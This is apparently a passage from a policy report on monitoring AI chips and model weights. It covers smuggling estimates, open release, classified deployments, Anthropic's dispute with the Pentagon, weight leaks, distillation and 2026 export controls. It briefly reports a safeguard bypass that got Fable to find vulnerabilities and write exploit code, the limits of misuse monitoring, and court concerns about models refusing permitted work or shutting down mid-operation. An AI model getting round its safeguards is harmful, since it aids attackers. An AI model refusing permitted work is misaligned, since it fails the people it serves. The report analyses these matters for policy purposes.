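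Earlier estimates were broadly similar. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from a Washington think tank, estimates 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

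The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about dealers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error would affect all three.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also partly arise because customs authorities sometimes classify goods or their origin differently.

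Counts based on individual documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because they include only chips named in available records. The findings are best read as confirmation that diversion happens, and they do little to establish whether the total is 300,000 or a million.

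### Prosecutions and inspections

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. The larger involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary, but specify only $510 million worth that reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

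Other cases are smaller, but some are better established. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

The second large case, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, has not led to public charges over missing chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors used the same kind of calculation in South Africa, and it had the same weakness, which is that the difference can have several explanations. The missing chips may have gone to China or been at a site Nvidia did not visit, or the records may be wrong. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached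 China.

Inspection was also slow. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia's general counsel stopped the sales after some of its inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

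Companies do much of this checking themselves. Nvidia's employees counted Megaspeed's processors, and in another case an unusually large order triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Under the newer rules, private laboratories test H200s and data centres screen their own customers. Companies have the access and technical knowledge that BIS officials may lack, but they earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the company had probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

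On 24 November 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia. The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) reports that the Justice Department based this view on its continuing investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed. Nvidia was not a target of either investigation and supplied information to both. The conclusion could change as the investigations proceed.

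On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers had moved computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed, which it was still investigating. He said the chips were reaching China through "our customers' customers' customer". These statements are compatible, because a seller can comply with every rule and still not know where its chips are, particularly if the rules mostly concern the first buyer.

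Insiders may know more than the seller or the government. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill still needed House approval. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform and would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also prohibit employers from retaliating.

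Such rewards could raise the share of smuggling that is detected, the number that matters most in Epoch AI's first estimate. They are also cheap, because the money comes from fines. But an employee in Singapore or China might reasonably doubt that an American law against retaliation would protect them much. Whistleblowers also usually report smuggling after it has happened, when the chips may be impossible to recover.

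### Whether strict controls help rival suppliers

Chip companies argue that export controls have a drawback that enforcement figures leave out. If American companies cannot sell competitive chips, they say, customers will buy from other suppliers, who will use the revenue to improve. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made this case in December 2025, saying that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress in AI and that Chinese customers would no longer accept deliberately weakened chips. He said he supported export controls but wanted to offer China "the most competitive chips we can". Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong. John Hall made a similar argument about nuclear supplies in 1956, and France's purchase of South African uranium showed that buyers sometimes do find other suppliers.

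Some sales figures support Huang. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects its revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. It is on course to take the largest share of the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei is also more competitive on cost than on speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, but only about 3.4 times the peak speed per dollar. The two chips may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for some kinds of work.

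Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei and still projects that its output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

Both sets of figures can be right, because Huawei can lead the Chinese market while making a small fraction of the world's AI computing power. A shortage of high-speed memory, rather than of customers, limits its output. Much of its recent production used stockpiled or smuggled foreign components, and with only Chinese memory its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. More revenue would help Huawei over time, but the company could not quickly use it to buy the memory or advanced manufacturing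 equipment that other export controls keep out of China.

This makes AI chips more like heavy water in the early 1960s, when only two countries had any to export, than like uranium. For now, a Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy enough Nvidia chips is likely to look for smuggled or rented ones as well as Huawei's. Epoch AI's estimate of all chips smuggled up to 2025 equals three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Strict controls without good monitoring may therefore hide many chips from regulators without making customers switch to a rival.

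The Chinese government's actions also weaken the argument. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale again, and Chinese regulators held up the H200 deals. If Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips, looser American rules would win back fewer sales than Nvidia hopes. Earlier American restrictions may have encouraged that policy, so Huang could still be partly right about how it began.

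Huang's claim that controls have not slowed China is harder to defend. In written testimony to a House committee, the China researcher Kyle Chan said that export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital had left Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, with far less computing power than their American competitors. They responded by making their models more efficient, for example by using only part of a model for each piece of text. That is evidence that the controls had an effect. The efficiency gains also mean that a given quantity of unmonitored chips can now produce a better model, and companies elsewhere can copy any methods that Chinese developers publish.

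## Model weights that leave the developer's custody

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights as well as their methods. Anyone can then download the weights, and the developer never learns how most people use them. Developers also cannot monitor a model they deliver to a classified government network, a stolen copy of the weights, or an imitation that a rival trains on the model's answers.

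| Route | What the developer can still see | What anyone can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Download counts and whatever users report | Nothing already downloaded |
| Delivery to a classified network | Only what the customer shares | The customer can delete its copies |
| Theft of weights | Perhaps traces of the break-in | Nothing, with any confidence |
| Copying through outputs | Accounts and questions | Future access, but not answers already collected |

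### Publication

A gigabit internet connection can download a trillion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight, in a little over two hours. The November 2026 rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences. This delay does limited harm because the chips will probably still be in the building when it ends, but a published model could spread around the world in that time.

A government can still order a developer in its territory to take down the weights and prohibit people there from using or sharing them. But it has no list of who holds copies, and each holder can supply others. If the developer is Chinese, American rules may not apply even to the original release. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because serving a large model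 to many thousands of users takes many chips. A small group running a single copy needs far fewer, so chip controls are better at limiting the scale of use than at preventing it.

Outsiders mostly learn how people use an open model when the users tell them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no way to stop it. Reuters knew about the tool because the researchers had described it in a paper. A military laboratory that published nothing could have done the same work unnoticed, so the documented cases show that military use happens but not how common it is.

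The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are only months behind the best closed American ones. That lag limits what safeguards on a closed model can achieve. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can give dangerous help with some task and restricts access to it. If open models are six months behind, people have about six months to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or tightening controls on dangerous materials, before a model with similar abilities is available to everyone. They can't expect the restriction to protect them after that.

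Defenders of open release have good arguments. Independent researchers can examine and test an open model without the developer's permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Users can adapt a model to their own language or trade, often cheaply, and nobody can suddenly take it away. That last advantage looked more important after June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers worldwide.

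Some of these benefits are inseparable from the monitoring gap. The hospital can keep its records private because no outsider can see what it does with the model, and a weapons laboratory can hide its work for the same reason. Open release makes the model easier to check but removes most oversight of how people use it. That is probably worthwhile for a model that offers little dangerous help. But someone has to make this judgement before release, with the tests available at the time, and no one can reverse the release if users later find abilities that the tests missed.

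### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

A developer can instead give its weights to a single known customer, as OpenAI did with Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft on the installation.

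Keating (2026), who visited Los Alamos National Laboratory in January 2026, reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that the weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. On 28 August the laboratory announced that o3 was running on the classified network. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

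Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips. If each matches an H100, their combined TPP is about 40.5 million, more than three times the level at which BIS now restricts rentals to Chinese companies. Even so, at 40% utilisation Venado would need about three years to perform 10²⁶ training operations, so the laboratory would have struggled to train the model it received in a few briefcases.

Los Alamos is probably better than most places at preventing file theft. Keating describes nuclear data there so sensitive that staff keep it on physical media instead of an accessible network. The armed guards protected the model weights on the way in, but the isolation that protects them from theft also prevents OpenAI from monitoring how researchers use the model.

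The laboratory's staff may also have different concerns from the developer's. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of its National Security AI Office, told Keating that he had never discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes this as a sign that at least some people there are not concerned about catastrophic risk. It is weak evidence about how carefully the laboratory works, since people can follow strict procedures without discussing catastrophe. But it suggests that outsiders should ask what the laboratory monitors, and not assume that it looks for the same problems as an AI company would.

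### Who monitors use on a classified network

The clearest description of monitoring on government networks comes from a lawsuit about Anthropic's models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive says it was the first leading AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the current name for the Defense Department.) *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) includes undisputed facts that show what happened to each of Anthropic's protections as its models moved onto those networks.

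Anthropic protects its commercial models in three ways. It trains them to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The training stays with the weights wherever they go. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the detection software still records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy becomes only a contractual promise, because Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it and can't directly see what the military does with the model.

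Anthropic also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a strong interest in saying so, because the Pentagon was accusing it of wanting to control military operations. But the government eventually stopped disputing the claim, which makes it more credible than most claims in a lawsuit.

The Pentagon can test a model before deploying it, and its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a top secret facility clearance. These checks protect the government from its supplier and were never meant to show how officials would use the model. Monitoring that use falls to the department's own lawyers and managers, its inspector general, congressional committees and, when a case reaches them, the courts.

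Oversight bodies such as an inspector general can work, since they can examine classified records that no company would see. An inspector could sensibly start with the recorded risk scores. But each score describes a single prompt, and a programme of mass surveillance could consist of millions of requests to summarise a document or match a name, none of which looks alarming alone. The inspector would also need to know which databases officials had connected to the model and what they did with the results.

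All of these overseers also belong to the same government as the user. They may give American citizens real but imperfect protection. A foreign government that wanted assurance about the same model would get none, just as the IAEA would not have accepted India's audits of its own reactor as inspection. By that standard, Los Alamos has had a monitoring gap since May 2025.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

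The Pentagon used Claude for some time under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, while discussing a new deployment, it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but insisted on keeping those two.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, as it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

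The Pentagon's main reason was that the armed forces, not a contractor, should decide how to use military equipment within the law. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. This was already the department's general policy. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute, quotes the January 2026 AI strategy in which the department judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow human intentions.

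Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

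The courts have split. On 27 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its models. The government's only written justification, a four-page memorandum, relied on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, leaving only its claim that it could not trust the company.

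On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the legal question was what Anthropic did, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse work the contract allowed. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the majority also worried about a model shutting down unexpectedly during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

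The two courts were applying different laws, and their views of the technology are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because a developer can have no control over a model after delivery and still influence it heavily beforehand through training. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The California court found no sign of malice, or that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. But a refusal that only annoys a health agency could matter much more in combat. The Pentagon's worry about refusals was reasonable, though testing the model or choosing another supplier would have addressed it without a designation meant for saboteurs.

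The outcome of the dispute would have made little difference to monitoring, because even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, Anthropic could not have checked whether it was obeying them. Canada had the same problem with India, which promised to use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes and then decided for itself that a nuclear explosion counted as peaceful. "All lawful uses" gives the Pentagon similar freedom, since its own lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful. American courts can overrule those lawyers, whereas nobody could overrule India, but the courts can act only if someone outside the Pentagon finds out about the use and can bring a case.

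A restriction that nobody can verify still has some value. It gives officials inside the department a reason to object, and it makes a breach more embarrassing if it is later disclosed. Anthropic and the Pentagon could also have agreed to inspections, for example by having an inspector general review the risk scores and report any breach of the two restrictions to Congress. That would have kept military secrets from the company and given neither side a veto over operations.

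AI suppliers keep more leverage over their customers than the countries that sold reactors and heavy water did, because a model falls behind within months and customers want the next one. Norway had almost nothing to offer Israel once Dimona was running. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and in August the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. This leverage weakens if competitors offer similar models on easier terms, as Hegseth pointed out. Israel likewise found Norwegian heavy water easier to buy than American.

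The dispute also tested whether a customer can give a model back. The Pentagon allowed six months to phase out Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. A willing customer can easily delete a model, but Anthropic cannot inspect the networks, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word that no copy remained.

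### Theft and copying through outputs

Someone who steals model weights has the same custody of them as a legitimate customer, but has not signed a contract. The known leaks have been fairly undramatic. In February 2023 Meta began giving its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. The leaked copy had a watermark, which could help establish where it came from but could not be used to get it back.

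Both leaks came from people who had access to the weights, so approving recipients in advance did not prevent them. Both became known because the weights appeared in public. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own computers. Known leaks are therefore a poor guide to how often theft happens, and they probably exclude the most serious cases. A developer may notice an intruder or an unusual data transfer during the theft. Once the thief has the file, the developer is in the same position as if it had published the weights, except that it may not know about the theft.

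A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training another model on large numbers of its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict export controls, so its account is not neutral. It was also the only party able to see the traffic, and outsiders depend heavily on developers for this kind of evidence.

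The developer can observe more on this route than on any other, because every question passes through its own computers. But it is hard to tell what the questions are for, since a company testing a product and a company building an imitation may both send millions of them. The developer can close suspicious accounts and may be able to slow the copying considerably, but it cannot retrieve answers the customer has already saved.

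The imitation will usually be less capable than the original, and it may be good only at the kinds of task its makers asked about. It may also lack the original's safeguards, since its makers choose which answers to train it on. If they then publish its weights, anyone can download abilities that the first developer kept behind an account system.

### The US control on weights

The United States had an export control on model weights for 22 months but never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the control, classified as 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some users and destinations that met security conditions. According to the official BIS summary, the control covered only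 closed-weight models, so it never applied to open releases.

Two additions made the control broader than an ordinary export licence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its jurisdiction to covered weights worldwide, including some that companies had produced abroad. The BIS *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to treat helping to train a covered model for a company based in certain countries as a warning sign. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that there were security conditions for storing advanced models in places with a high risk of diversion.

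The control formally took effect on 13 January 2025, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that when BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule that May, it told its enforcement officials not to enforce any of it, including the control on weights. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control, and Holland & Knight confirms that both 4E091 and the provision extending it to foreign-produced weights are gone. In the November rule, BIS acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

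Enforcing the control would have made less difference than its ambitious scope suggests. It exempted publication and did not apply to deliveries inside the United States, such as the one to Los Alamos. A licence requirement would have been unlikely to stop a thief, and it would not have covered customers who copy a model through its answers, because they never receive the weights. By Kaplan's figures, the control would also have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

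The control would have mattered most when a company wanted to place its largest closed models in a foreign data centre. BIS would have known about such transfers in advance and could have required good security, which might have prevented some thefts. The control might also have helped in cases like the reported plan by Chinese engineers to take home models built in Malaysia. The new rule can restrict the renting of computing power, but there is no longer a general control on carrying the finished weights across the border.

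Several other rules still apply, including the licence requirements for advanced chips and for data centres with Chinese customers. In May 2025, BIS also issued a policy statement, separate from the Diffusion Rule, on training models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS warned that this training might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that foreign companies doing it could be added to the US trade blacklist. The prohibitions on those uses predate the statement and do not depend on 4E091.

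WilmerHale reports that the November rule also lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or places, although it's unclear whether BIS could use this provision for weights. The Commerce Department had already demanded a licence for two of Anthropic's models in June without relying on 4E091. Laws against hacking and trade secret theft cover stolen weights, at least when a court can reach the thief. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the government how many copies of its weights exist or where they are.

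## Emergency and interim controls on AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China each tried to control their most capable AI models before they had a permanent rule for doing so. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models immediately, then lifted the order less than three weeks later. In October China proposed export controls on the weights of its leading models and required exporters to start registering immediately, while the draft was still open for public comment. Unlike the American order, which could stop people from using a model, the Chinese register can't block exports by itself, but the government can use it to track some of what is leaving the country.

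### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Since Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, it turned the models off for everyone.

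The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including competitors', found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

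If that is right, the government withdrew Fable over something that people could already do with other models. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the Commerce Department has published neither the letter nor its evidence. Press reports at the time said the problem was more serious because the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

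The government seems to have intended a recall until Anthropic fixed the fault. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government hoped Anthropic would solve the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible". On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could name its users. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks. It had been available for three days before the order.

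Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises probably matter more than the classifier, which mainly blocks one technique, because early access lets outsiders find problems before release.

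Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies who had been using the models. According to InfoQ, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Defenders who relied on it to find such issues lost access for at least two weeks.

The order also targeted a model whose use Anthropic could monitor relatively well. The company had required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

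### The legal basis

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown analysed its legal basis in an article on Mondaq. (The article puts the second letter one week after the first, but its own dates, like Anthropic's, make it two.)

The letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

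Mayer Brown identifies several new features of the letter. It covered AI models themselves, whereas earlier rules had covered their weights. Under the 2018 act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not specify what item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. It also treated answering a user's questions over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's advice on remote access to software from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The letter applied to every foreign person in the world, although the military intelligence provision concerns particular countries.

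The government had some basis for its concern, as Mayer Brown acknowledges, since the models' reported abilities would interest a foreign intelligence service. That supports requiring a licence for some users, but less clearly for a Canadian employee of an American customer. One such customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the controls have ended, the court may have little left to decide.

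If so, the legal question will remain open in the next emergency. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by using an existing holding category for newly controlled items and publishing technical limits. Mayer Brown suggests doing this after the government has worked out which features of a model concern it. The November rule on rented chips doesn't resolve the question because it covers the use of chips, not access to a model.

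### The unpublished review framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the President ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

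In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would miss models if major developers declined to take part or if the government defined its criteria too narrowly. Thirty days might also be too short to find the risks.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as government-approved. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary preapproval system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto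 Licensing System* made the same argument in August, noting that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July. The government's request was harder to decline because a competitor had just lost its best model, even though that competitor had refused nothing.

This comparison is fair but understates the problem. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a procedure and usually a way to appeal. In June 2026, companies faced something close to a licensing system with none of these.

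The framework could have supplied them, but the government kept it secret. An official said in early August that the administration had finalised it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that mainly large companies had read it, and that the government had largely left out developers of open models. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could also show their models to foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

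Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. That reason does not apply to who must take the test, how long it lasts or what happens after a failure. Leaving out open-model developers is especially unwise, because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a public standard for rating the severity of a bypass. Their proposal scores a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that led to the June letter would score close to zero on the first measure. A government using such a standard might still have acted, but it would have had to explain why it did so despite that score.

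The administration has since put more emphasis on companies' own checks. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls on models, a company team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no new legal requirements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could substantially improve oversight, but the companies will choose and pay them.

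The government's own capacity is small. The federal centre that tested Fable's safeguards has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The public currently has little means of knowing whether the review works well.

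### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, and asked for comments on the draft. MOFCOM published the proposal in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI. China would prohibit exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

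The most important entry for model weights covers the "core technology" of large models, which also includes source code and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- It ranks among the global top ten in public evaluations.

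The first test is the one the United States used in its abandoned control on model weights, and no model currently meets it. ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The second test does more. Many Chinese developers save computing power by building models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, a word or piece of a word. A common approximation is:

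training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, as its name indicates, uses 95 billion of them at a time. By this formula, the developer could train it on about 175 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁶ operations. If every parameter were active, it would reach that threshold at about 7 trillion tokens. A limit based only on training operations would therefore miss some very large models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including this one and Moonshot's Kimi K3. However, developers could avoid a 2-trillion-parameter test by building models with 1.9 trillion.

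The top-ten test is the least predictable. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and different rankings often disagree. A model could qualify on safety, training efficiency or usage, even if it is otherwise mediocre. It could also enter or leave the top ten because of a competitor's release, so a company might not know in March whether it will need a licence in June.

Under separate entries, China would prohibit exports of models trained on what it classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* presents the use of important data as an extra condition for the size and ranking tests. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat it as a separate ground for control, which would make the rule considerably broader. Their reading of the draft is more detailed and probably more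 reliable.

### Services, local copies and open release

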